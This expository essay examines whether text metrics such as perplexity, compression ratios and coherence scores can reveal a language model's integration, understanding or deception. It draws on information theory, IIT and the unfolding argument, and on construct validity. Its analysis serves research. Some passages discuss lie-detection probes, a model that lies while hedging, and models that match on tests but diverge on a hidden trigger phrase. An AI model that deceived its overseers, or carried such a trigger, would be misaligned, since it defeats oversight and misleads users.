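# Inferring a Language Model's Internal Properties from Information Metrics of Its Text

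## What the metrics compute and what is inferred from them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text, given the words so far. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that do this using billions of numbers set during training. They write by picking a next word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The resulting text is easy to measure. A file compressor can measure how repetitive it is in a fraction of a second, and a second language model can score how predictable or coherent it is. Some researchers take such scores as a sign that the model that wrote the text binds information into a whole, understands what it writes, or is deceiving its reader.

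Inferring an internal property of the model from a text's score means reasoning from an effect back to one of its many possible causes. To judge the inference, one has to know where in the model's operation the score arises and exactly what the property's name means.

### From prompt to text

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How the text is split depends on the model and the language. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title by Einstein. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which its layers then transform in sequence. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, while the weights are fixed by training. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the weights. So if anything in the model distinguishes one answer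 from another, such as a fact that it represented but left out, it should be in the activations.

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives the last step of the computation as p = softmax(W·e), where e is the final activation vector and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product W·e contains a raw score, or logit, for every token. Softmax raises Euler's number (2.718…) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1. In the textbook's example, the context is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is reduced to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

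*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that the forward computation is deterministic. Chance enters only when a program draws a token from the distribution, using a method the operator chooses. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to make the text generic and repetitive. Sampling draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, usually after dividing the logits by the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59; at 10, all four words have probabilities close to 0.25. The network and its activations are the same in each case.

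A reader of the finished text sees the tokens but not the probabilities the model computed. One of the models studied in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026) has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, so at each step it computes 100,278 probabilities and adds one token to the text. Scores therefore fall into three groups according to the access they need.

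| Kind of score | What the researcher needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only metric | The written text | Compression ratio, most coherence scores |
| Probability metric | The probabilities that a named model assigns to tokens | Surprisal, entropy, perplexity |
| Activation-level measure | The numbers inside the network while it processes text | Probe scores, estimates of integration |

A researcher who scores a chatbot's answer with GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, is using GPT-2's probabilities rather than the chatbot's. The score is a function of the answer's text and GPT-2, so it can carry no more information about the chatbot than the text does. Only the chatbot's own probabilities provide information about it beyond the text. Even those may not determine its internal organization, since differently built networks can compute the same outputs.

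### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came:

surprisal(wᵢ) = −log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, with natural logarithms the nat. A token with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprisal, and a token with probability 1/8 carries three. Entropy is the surprisal to expect before the token arrives, averaged over everything that might come:

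H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

For the four words after "So long and thanks for" it comes to 1.75 bits; four equally likely words would give 2. Perplexity averages the surprisal over a text of n tokens and undoes the logarithm:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) ]

The quantity inside the brackets is the log-perplexity.

Suppose a model assigns the tokens in the four-token text "The cat sat down" probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Their surprisals are 3, 2, 2 and 1 bits, which add up to 8. The log-perplexity is therefore 2 bits per token (1.39 nats), and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result, since the whole text has a probability of 1/256 and the fourth root of 256 is 4. The perplexity would also be 4 if the model had to predict each token from four equally likely options.

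The example does not determine the entropy at each step. "Sat" had a probability of 1/4 and so a surprisal of 2 bits. If the remaining 3/4 was all on one other word, the entropy at that step was 0.81 bits, and the model had put most of its probability on a word that did not appear. If 96 other words shared the 3/4 evenly, the entropy was 5.75 bits. The text and its perplexity are the same in both cases.

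Perplexity also depends on both the text and the model, so the perplexity of a text is defined only once the model is specified. A textbook chapter, *N-gram Language Models*, gives an example with a language of three color words. The text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 3 for a model that gives each color a probability of 1/3, and 1.89 for a model that gives red 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. The chapter also reports results for three word-counting models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that looked at the previous word 170, and the one that looked at the previous two words 109. Because the formula divides by the number of tokens and models split text into tokens differently, Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer.

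### Compression ratios and coherence scores

A compressor such as gzip needs no language model. It looks for strings that have already occurred in the file and replaces each repeat with a short reference to the earlier one. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) defines the compression ratio as

R(x) = C(x) / |x|

where C(x) is the compressed size in bytes and |x| the original size. A lower ratio means more regular text. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) puts compressed size over original size in the same way and recommends the ratio as a fast score for repetition across a model's outputs. Other papers turn it around. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) it is the original size divided by the compressed size, so that higher means more redundant. *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (2023) subtracts the compressed fraction from one. A text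 of 1,000 bytes that shrinks to 400 thus has a "compression ratio" of 0.4, 2.5 or 0.6, and anyone who carries the meaning of "higher" from one paper to the next can get the sign of a result wrong. The last of these papers also used GPT-4 itself as a compressor. GPT-4 reached its high ratio by discarding key information, which gzip, being lossless, cannot do.

Coherence scores vary more in how they are computed. The most common kind converts each sentence into a vector and averages the similarity between neighboring sentences, so text scores higher for staying on topic but also for repeating itself. Another uses a classifier trained to distinguish passages in their original order from shuffled ones. A third uses a language model to grade the text, so the grade depends on the judging model and the wording of the instruction. All of these scores describe the text, which can be coherent even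 when the model that produced it is very simple. *N-gram Language Models* prints sentences from a model that counted four-word sequences in Shakespeare, including the coherent sentence "It cannot be but so." The model had copied it from *King John*, since after "It cannot be" its counts allowed only six continuations, one of them a period.

In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), whether machine text is more predictable than human text depends on whether predictability is measured by compression or perplexity. The machine text was less compressible, with a mean gzip ratio of 0.587 against 0.541 for the human text, but it had a lower perplexity under GPT-2, at 30.2 against 40.0. A likely reason is that gzip exploits only strings that recur within the same document, whereas GPT-2 also uses the statistics of English it learned in training. Varied but conventional wording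 would then compress poorly and still have low perplexity.

### Three quantities that go by the name of predictability

Writers on language models often conflate three things: how well a model predicts other people's text, how predictable its own text is, and how uncertain its predictions were as it generated that text.

The *Wall Street Journal* figures measure how well a model predicts text written by others. They describe the model's skill on that kind of text and can be computed without the model writing anything. The GPT-2 perplexities of 40.0 for human text and 30.2 for machine text measure how predictable a text is to a scoring model, which may or may not be the model that wrote it. A model's uncertainty while writing is the entropy of its next-token distribution at each step, given the actual prompt.

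The perplexity an outside scorer computes for a text can differ widely from the writer's uncertainty while producing it. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a random string of letters, a capable model will assign almost all its probability to the correct token at each step, so its entropy is near zero. A scorer given only the reply, without the request, will assign the same string a very low probability, so the measured perplexity is high.

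Decoding settings can make these quantities differ even when the model that wrote the text also scores it. In the earlier example of the four words after "So long and thanks for", the model's distribution has an entropy of 1.75 bits. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 sharpens the distribution and lowers its entropy to 1.34 bits. The sampled words are usually scored with the model's unsharpened probabilities, which gives an average surprisal of 1.47 bits. All three values come from the same logits, and they are equal only when the operator samples at a temperature of 1 with no further filtering and scores with the same model and prompt.

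Scheibner and colleagues found a related gap when models read text instead of generating it. They gave four models real English text and computed the average surprisal of the actual tokens (which they call code length) and the average entropy of the models' predictions. With long contexts, the two averages agreed closely for three of the models, but for Qwen3 8B the entropy was systematically lower than the surprisal. Its surprisal matched that of the other models, so it predicted the text about as well as they did but was overconfident. Someone who measured only entropy would have wrongly concluded that Qwen3 predicted the text better.

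### Measures on the activations

The most common activation-level measure is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation vector from inside the network and predicts a label. A researcher collects, say, a thousand true and a thousand false statements, runs the model on each, saves the activations at one layer, and fits a weighted sum of them that is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The researcher then tests the probe on new statements. Success shows that the label can be recovered from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

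Reports on probes and other detectors often give AUROC and balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest answers score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, requires a cut-off between "lie" and "honest". It is the average of the share of positives and the share of negatives that the detector classifies correctly. The averaging matters when one class is rare. With 90 honest answers and 10 lies, a detector that labels every answer honest is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

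### Integration, understanding and deception

Each of the three properties has a working definition that leaves a dispute unsettled.

Integration is the degree to which a system works as a whole and cannot be split into parts that would do the same separately. The best-known measure is φ, the central quantity of integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. To define φ, one imagines cutting the system in two by replacing the signals between the halves with noise, then measures how much less tightly the system's present state constrains its past and future states. φ is the smallest such loss across all possible cuts. Two computers with no connection between them have a φ of zero as a pair, because cutting between them loses nothing. φ is defined in terms of causes inside a system, and a text has no such causes to cut.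 Critics of the theory dispute whether φ has anything to do with consciousness. For a language model, it is also unclear whether the system would be the network as a mathematical object or the chips that run it. Many authors use "integration" more loosely, for any statistical dependence between parts.

A workable definition of understanding is that the model has internal states that track what a text is about and uses them to handle new questions, rewordings and consequences. On a purely behavioral view, understanding is just the ability to handle these. Others hold that it requires contact with the world beyond text. Jurafsky and Martin take a middle position. They cite the distributional hypothesis that some aspects of meaning can be learned from text alone, and grant that interaction with the world can help build more powerful models. The definition at least excludes the Shakespeare counter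 above, which produced a good sentence but could do nothing else with it.

Deception, in the narrow sense that matters for detection, is saying what one believes to be false, whereas error is saying something false while believing it or having no belief about it. Language models make many such errors, called hallucinations, because their training favors predictable and coherent text, and Jurafsky and Martin note that the basic algorithms have no way to enforce truth. A statement can also be both true and a lie, as when someone who wrongly thinks a shop is shut tells a rival that it is open. Checking a statement against the facts therefore cannot show whether it was a lie, because that depends on what the speaker believed. The main dispute is whether a language model has beliefs or only something that plays part of their role. Other disputes concern whether deception requires an intention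 to mislead, whether a misleading selection of truths should count, and how to treat a model that plays a liar because the user asked for one.

### When a score measures a property

Psychologists faced the same problem, since they cannot inspect a student's anxiety directly either. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the standard account of how to handle it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property its users say it measures, when no single observable outcome can define that property.

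Their example is an imaginary test X that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating, but not to justify claiming that X measures proneness to anxiety, because X might equally measure academic ambition. Other correlations help to decide between the two explanations. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or value-orientation. The positive correlations are convergent evidence because different ways of measuring the same property agree. The near-zero correlations are discriminant evidence because they count against the explanation that X measures ambition.

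Those two terms come from Campbell and Fiske (1959), *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, which also gives examples of real tests that did badly. One is a 1934 study that measured eight traits of schoolchildren, such as courtesy and honesty, both by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Even among the four traits that came out best, classmates' ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated between 0.10 and 0.16, so the scores mostly reflected the method. Text metrics can also agree because they share a method. Entropy and perplexity computed from one model's probabilities will often rise and fall together, and their agreement is weak evidence that either tracks anything beyond those probabilities.

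Another of Cronbach and Meehl's cases is even closer to perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts someone else's words. Psychologists had measured empathy by how well a judge could predict another person's answers to a questionnaire after briefly observing that person. A mathematical analysis showed that the score depended on several habits that affect how the judge perceives anyone, so it could not serve as evidence of skill at reading particular people.

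Vague definitions alone don't prevent a metric from becoming useful. The notion of temperature began with some things feeling hotter than others. People came to trust the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with touch and were more regular, and they eventually used theory and thermometers to correct their original judgments of hot and cold. A metric for understanding could in principle develop the same way, provided that its results keep fitting into a growing body of laws. Cronbach and Meehl are strict about this condition and hold that an author cannot maintain a claim that repeatedly meets negative results.

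Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought earlier accounts of validity relied too heavily on correlation. They required only that the attribute exist and that variations in it cause variations in the score. This standard is simpler to state but harder to meet, because a score may correlate with a property across a hundred models only because both depend on a third factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives an example. When researchers extract general "capabilities" from benchmark results with the statistical models that psychologists use for human intelligence, the result is often a proxy for the language model's size.

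Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies the causal requirement to psychological tests of language models and coins the term "measurement phantoms" for statistical regularities that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. In one of Lin's examples, models given moral dilemmas showed human-like preferences, such as saving more lives, but many of these preferences reversed when experimenters relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Lin holds that even a stable pattern would not have been enough, because good statistics don't establish what in the model, if anything, the score refers to.

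The temperature example shows the same difficulty for entropy. Entropy fell from 1.75 to 1.34 bits while every activation stayed the same, so a change in the model's integration, understanding or honesty could not have caused the fall. An experimenter can hold temperature, prompt, length and topic fixed. Experiments are then needed to establish whether each metric still depends partly on the internal property, unless a proof already shows that it cannot.

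## Proofs about what outputs can reveal of a system's inner workings

The most general proof on this subject is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Suppose that a state D inside a model influences a text T, and that a researcher computes a score S from T alone. Then

I(D; S) ≤ I(D; T)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the average uncertainty about another. The score can keep what the text carries about D or lose some of it. It cannot add any, because D affects S only through T.

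Suppose a model is deceptive in half of its answers. It hedges in 80% of the deceptive answers and 20% of the honest ones, and nothing else in the text differs. The text then carries 0.28 bits about whether an answer is deceptive, and no formula applied to it can classify answers as deceptive or honest with more than 80% accuracy. A score that misclassifies hedging one time in ten carries 0.17 bits, and someone who guesses from it is right 74% of the time.

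The inequality limits the score to the information the text carries about D. How much that is remains an open question, so the inequality doesn't rule out text metrics. Whether the model is deceptive is at most one bit of information. In the earlier example, the word after "So long and thanks for" had an entropy of 1.75 bits, so even one token has room for the answer, and a page has room for it hundreds of times over. If a model began every lie with a particular word, a simple word search would find the lies.

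The limit matters most when the text carries no information about the property, which happens when systems that differ in the property produce the same texts with the same probabilities. The informative proofs are therefore about pairs of systems with matching behavior, and the best-developed ones concern φ.

### The unfolding argument

A neural network is feed-forward if signals run through it in one direction only, and recurrent if some of them loop back. Every feed-forward network has a φ of zero. φ is the loss from the least damaging cut, and cutting all connections from the rest of the network into its first units loses nothing, because those units receive nothing from it. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) uses this fact against integrated information theory (IIT) and other theories that identify consciousness with a causal structure. It starts from the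 theorem that both kinds of network are universal function approximators, which means that with enough units, either can reproduce any input-output function as closely as one likes. Any recurrent network can therefore be replaced by a feed-forward one that behaves the same way, a step the paper calls unfolding.

Their argument has four premises. Science relies on physical measurements, which in consciousness research rest on people's reports of their experience. Every recurrent system has feed-forward counterparts with the same input-output function, and vice versa. No experiment can distinguish such counterparts unless it measures their internal workings. Finally, researchers cannot assume that some measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to find. They conclude that a theory such as IIT is either false or outside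 science. It is false if its proponents allow that a recurrent system's feed-forward counterpart may be conscious, and outside science if they deny this, because no experiment can support the denial.

Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon who replaces the recurrent sound-processing areas of a patient's brain with a feed-forward implant. The implant turns the same incoming nerve signals into the same outgoing ones, so the patient describes the sound of rain just as before. Every experiment on hearing also gives the same result, although the causal structure of that part of the brain is now completely different.

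The substitution can also raise φ. Suppose a feed-forward network computes some function F. Between two of its layers, one can insert a recurrent device that has a large φ and applies an invertible function g, followed by feed-forward layers that compute the inverse of g. The two additions cancel, so the network still computes F, but its φ is now that of the device, which can be arbitrarily large. Behavior therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on φ.

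Feed-forward versions usually need many more units than recurrent ones, so Doerig and colleagues accept that φ may be a good marker of consciousness in humans. A brain has to fit inside a skull, recurrent wiring saves space, and efficient processing happens to go with being awake. Such a correlation could be real and medically useful among brains, but it would be a poor guide to a language model, which engineers built under quite different constraints.

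Differences in φ don't always reflect differences in efficiency. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) constructs feed-forward twins with exactly as many internal states as the recurrent originals, so size can't explain the difference in φ. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (Hanson and Walker, 2020) gives the example of an electronic tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. The controlling circuit steps through eight memory states, which three bits can hold. With one random assignment of bit patterns to the states, the circuit needed feedback and had a φ above zero. With a carefully chosen assignment, information flowed in only one direction and φ was zero, though the circuit still counted to eight with the same memory. Not every computation has a feed-forward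 twin of equal size, because the states must fall into nested groups whose members always move together.

### Two networks with the same outputs

A universal approximator can get arbitrarily close to a function, but small differences may remain that enough data might expose. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by presenting two networks whose outputs match exactly and that are small enough to work through by hand.

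The first network is recurrent and has four units, each either on or off. At every step, each unit receives the states of the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on, a computation called parity. The units are noisy and compute parity correctly with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The experimenter sets unit 1 as the input, lets the network update twice, and reads unit 1 again as the output.

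To see what this network does, write each unit's state s as +1 when the unit is off and −1 when it is on. Parity then becomes multiplication. Without noise, the states after the first update are

unit 2 = s₁s₃s₄, unit 3 = s₁s₂s₄, unit 4 = s₁s₂s₃

and the second update sets unit 1 to the product of these three:

s₁³ s₂² s₃² s₄² = s₁

The squares all equal 1, so the starting states of units 2, 3 and 4 drop out, and without noise the output would equal the input. With noise, a unit that is right with probability p contributes a factor of 2p − 1. The four factors multiply to 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155, so the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%.

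The second network is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is a coin flip unless the experimenter sets it, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly with probability 0.697. Two copies in a row give a factor of 0.394 × 0.394 = 0.155, so if the experimenter sets unit 1 and reads unit 3 two updates later, the output again equals the input 57.8% of the time. This holds from all 16 starting states.

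The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits. φ is calculated from the cut that severs the inputs to unit 1, the least reliable unit, and makes its two states equally likely. The loss is the probability that all four units are right (0.440) times log₂(2 × 0.78) (0.642). The chain has a φ of zero because its first unit has no inputs to sever.

An experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at this delay can't tell which network is being tested. Every result is equally probable under both networks, so even a million trials leave the odds unchanged. A more general proof covers any test that mistakenly declares a network integrated at most 5% of the time. Given only these data, such a test will also declare the recurrent network integrated at most 5% of the time, however long it runs.

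Recording one interior unit is enough to tell the recurrent network from the chain. If units 3 and 4 start in opposite states, unit 2 of the recurrent network has a 0.80 probability of being the opposite of the input after one update. In the chain, unit 2 has a 0.697 probability of matching the input. He and colleagues assumed a sensor that errs 10% of the time. With that sensor, recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network in about 17 trials, and recording all four units takes about four trials.

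"Identical behavior" here means that the two networks match when the experimenter waits for two updates. After one update, with the next unit in the chain read as usual, the probability of a given output differs between them by up to 0.477; after three, it differs by up to 0.074. Someone who can vary the delay could therefore tell these two networks apart from outside. But He and colleagues also prove that for any recurrent network of n units and any number of updates T, there is a feed-forward network of n(T + 1) units that matches it exactly after T updates and has a φ of zero. For the four-unit network, that means 12 units for two updates and 404 for a hundred.

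He and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish between implementations from behavior alone, but can do so with recordings and interventions. Similarly, in trained language models, they found that runs with similar accuracy relied on different numbers of components.

### What the dissociation means for the theory

Proponents of IIT do not dispute the mathematics. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) lists among the theory's implications that functionally equivalent systems may differ in consciousness, and illustrates this with its own small example networks. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) explains that consciousness in IIT depends on a system's causal structure rather than on what the system does. For instance, a standard computer that simulates a small integrated network has a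 very different causal structure from the network itself.

Albantakis answers the charge that this makes the theory untestable by arguing that theories of consciousness get their support from healthy adults, who know from their own experience that their reports are genuine. A theory that explains their experience well can then be extended to systems nobody can check. The unfolded twin's reports have no such backing, so they do not count against the theory.

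The fourth premise of the unfolding argument is also open to doubt. Scientists might come to trust measurements of brain activity as they came to trust thermometers, first because the measurements agree with reports in ordinary cases and then because they fit into a successful theory.

*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) argues that the appeal to experience defeats itself. If consciousness as IIT defines it is cut off from everything measurable, it has no effect on what people say. Reports of experience are then untrustworthy, yet IIT's axioms rest on them. Hanson and Walker argue that IIT's proponents switch standards. In the laboratory, the proponents infer consciousness from outward signs such as sleep and verbal report, but they call the feed-forward twin unconscious because of its internal encoding.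 The two tollbooths refute IIT under the first standard, and no evidence could refute it under the second.

The two sides of this dispute disagree about whether φ has anything to do with consciousness, but both accept that input-output behavior does not determine φ. A researcher who wants to infer φ from text therefore doesn't need to resolve the dispute. A compression ratio or perplexity might still correlate with φ among networks of similar construction, but testing this would require computing φ from the networks' internal structure, and Albantakis notes that the full calculation is feasible only for very small networks.

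### Hoel's argument about language models

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026; first posted in December 2025) uses substitution to argue that no current language model is conscious. In Hoel's account, testing any theory of consciousness means comparing the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience an experimenter infers from the system's reports and behavior. Replacing the system with another that has the same inputs and outputs leaves the inference unchanged. If the prediction changes, it conflicts with the inference, and the theory is false. If no replacement ever changes the prediction, the theory depends on behavior alone, so prediction and inference cannot disagree and the theory is trivial. Hoel had worked out this dilemma earlier with Johannes Kleiner.

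Hoel argues that theories based on function, such as global workspace theory, are vulnerable to unfolding because one can also substitute programs. Doerig and colleagues had thought these theories were safe. Every computable function f has a shortest program that computes it, and f alone determines which program that is. If a theory assigns different experiences to the shortest program and the one actually running, swapping them can refute the theory. A theory that always assigns them the same experience is trivial, because it makes no use of how the actual program works.

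Hoel considers language models especially vulnerable to this argument because they closely resemble systems that cannot be conscious. One such system is a lookup table, which stores a reply for every possible input. A theory could base a verdict of consciousness only on the table's input-output function, and Hoel has already dismissed such theories as trivial. A companion essay, The Intrinsic Perspective's *Proving (literally) that ChatGPT isn't conscious*, adds that a feed-forward network can implement the table with one hidden unit per entry. The table then consists of artificial neurons and matrix multiplications, as a language model does, and Hoel sees too little difference between the two for a theory to call one conscious and the other not. The argument does not apply to humans because they never stop learning. A fixed table might match a person at one moment, but it would not go on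 to learn as the person does.

Several steps in this argument can be challenged. Hoel argues that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory could count these models as conscious, and concludes that they are not conscious. That follows only if such a theory could capture every fact about consciousness, and it might not. The first half of the dilemma also requires the experimenter to trust the substitute's reports as much as the original's, which Albantakis refuses to do in defending IIT. It is also debatable how closely a language model resembles a table, since the model uses the same weights for every conversation, while each entry in the table is independent of the others.

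One reader of the essay asked whether a model might be conscious during training, when its weights change. Hoel's conclusion is about deployed models, whose weights are fixed. Hoel also argues that a chatbot doesn't learn during a conversation, because the program feeds the whole exchange back in before each reply. Anyone who counts the resulting changes in the activations as learning will disagree.

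If these objections succeed, language models could still be conscious, but text metrics could not distinguish a model from its lookup table. Both would give the same replies, so any score computed from those replies would be the same.

### Block's lookup table and understanding

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly, which is close to the purely behavioral view of understanding. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass as an intelligent conversation partner for that hour, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, since all the intelligence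 in its replies came from the programmers. If so, whether a reply shows intelligence depends partly on the process that produced it.

The usual objection is that such a machine is physically impossible. With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, as in one of the models Scheibner and colleagues studied, there are about 10⁸⁰ sequences of 16 tokens, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block's machine needs only the sensible sequences, but if ten continuations make sense at each step, there are still 10⁸⁰ of them after 80 tokens, which is about a paragraph.

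Block's answer was that the machine only has to be logically possible. A logically possible machine that responds sensibly without being intelligent is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as responding sensibly. It is much weaker support for the claim that sensible responses are poor evidence of intelligence in the actual world, where nobody can build the table. A machine of feasible size that responds sensibly in conversations nobody has stored must use patterns that many conversations share. Internal states that track such patterns are a good part of what the working definition of understanding requires.

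But the argument from size depends on the conversation being open-ended. A table needs only 1,000 entries to answer a fixed test of 1,000 questions, and only one to print a good essay. The printed essay has the same compression ratio, coherence score and GPT-2 perplexity as the original because the text is the same. A long exchange in which the questioner keeps thinking up new questions can be good evidence of understanding, but a score on a finished text is much weaker evidence because a machine with a single entry could have produced that text.

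### When the same outputs do fix the representation

All of these cases pair the same behavior with different inner workings. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a result that points the other way, at least for a model's final layer. There, as before, the matrix W turns the final activation vector e into logits. Suppose that two models have final vectors of the same length d, and that they produce the same logits for every input x in some set:

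W₂e₂(x) = W₁e₁(x)

Two further conditions are necessary. The first model's vectors must point in enough different directions to span the whole d-dimensional space. Both matrices must also have rank d, which means that every direction in the final layer makes some difference to the logits. Under these conditions there is one invertible matrix M, the same for all inputs in the set, that converts the first model's final vectors into the second's:

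e₂(x) = M e₁(x)

Because W₂ has rank d, a fixed linear map recovers e₂(x) from the logits. Another fixed linear map produces the logits from e₁(x), so combining the two gives a linear map from e₁(x) to e₂(x). The same reasoning gives a linear map from e₂(x) to e₁(x). Since the vectors span the space, these two maps are inverses of each other.

For example, the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" could come from the activation vector (1, 1) and a matrix with the rows (1.0, 0.2), (0.5, 0.4), (0, 0.1) and (−0.3, −0.2). Another model could have the activation vector (2, 1) and the same rows with the first number in each halved. The two models would have different activations but the same four logits. Here, M is the matrix that doubles the first coordinate.

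Real models turn the logits into probabilities, which stay the same if every logit rises by the same amount. The two matrices can therefore differ by an extra vector added to every row without changing the probabilities. If the final layer also adds a fixed bias to each logit, the activation vectors can differ by a constant shift. In general, the relation between the two models is therefore an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal outputs imply nearly aligned representations. The error depends on W and can be large if some directions in the final layer barely affect the logits.

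The theorem implies that if a probe can separate true statements from false ones using a weighted sum of one model's final activations, then another probe can separate the same statements equally well using some weighted sum of the other model's final activations and an adjusted cut-off. In this limited sense, behavior does determine what is inside a model. This is consistent with the unfolding argument, because two models can arrive at equivalent final layers through completely different computations, and φ depends on those computations. The theorem does not cover information that a model represents in a middle layer and discards before the last one.

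The "behavior" in the theorem includes far more information than a text. It consists of all the logits for every input in the set, or 100,278 numbers per input for the vocabulary above. The set must also contain at least d inputs, and d is in the thousands for large models. A single context would determine almost nothing, because any nonzero vector could produce the four logits in the example with a suitable matrix.

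A finished text shows only one sampled token at each step. A researcher could estimate the probabilities it was drawn from by running the same prompt many times, but this would take a very large number of runs. A token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will appear about 100 times in 100,000 runs, give or take 10, so even then the researcher could estimate its probability only to within about 10%. The researcher would then have to repeat this for thousands of other prompts.

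A probability metric can discard almost as much information, even when it uses the writer's own probabilities. In the earlier example, the two possible distributions for "sat" gave the text the same perplexity, even though they cannot come from the same W and the same final vector.

Even with complete logits, a researcher would learn only about the inputs in the set. Two models' outputs can match on every prompt in a test but differ on a trigger phrase outside it. For that phrase, M may not convert one model's activations into the other's.

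## Correlations between compression, perplexity and understanding

The proofs do not show whether any score correlates with understanding in practice. The best evidence that one does comes from measuring how well models predict text written by people.

### Prediction as compression

A model that predicts a text well can also compress it. Arithmetic coding does this by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual token's share, divides that among the possible second tokens, and continues to the end of the text. The width of the final interval equals the model's probability for the whole text, and a receiver with the same model can recover the text from a number inside it. "The cat sat down" had a probability of 1/256 in the earlier example, so specifying a number in its interval takes about 8 bits, which matches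 its total surprisal. Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that on long texts real coders come within a couple of bits of the total surprisal. This doesn't include the bits needed to store the model, which the receiver also needs.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts a model's weights to lower the average surprisal of a very large body of text, which amounts to training a compressor. Researchers call the average surprisal the loss, or cross-entropy, and it equals the log-perplexity.

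The argument for linking compression to understanding is that some tokens are hard to predict without understanding. After "17 × 24 =", a model that can tell only that a three-digit number is coming has 900 candidates and needs 9.8 bits to encode the answer. A model that can multiply needs almost none. Memorizing the answer would work just as well for this product, but there are too many products to memorize, and the same is true of the endings of proofs and the outputs of programs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, goes further and holds that the intelligence of modern AI comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus, and that most other methods only harness that intelligence.

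### Compression and benchmark scores

Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this idea systematically in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024). They measured how many bits per character about 30 public models from different organizations needed to encode web pages, Python code and mathematical papers. Counting per character instead of per token removed most of the effect of different tokenizers, and the texts were recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. The researchers compared the results with average scores on 12 benchmarks, matching web pages with tests of knowledge and common sense, code with tests of coding, and mathematical papers with tests of mathematical reasoning. In all three areas, the average benchmark score rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

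A correlation of −0.95 means that a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores, which is very high for models with different designs and training data. One would also expect it if size, data and computing power improved both numbers at once, as Kearns found for the general "capabilities" that researchers extract from benchmarks.

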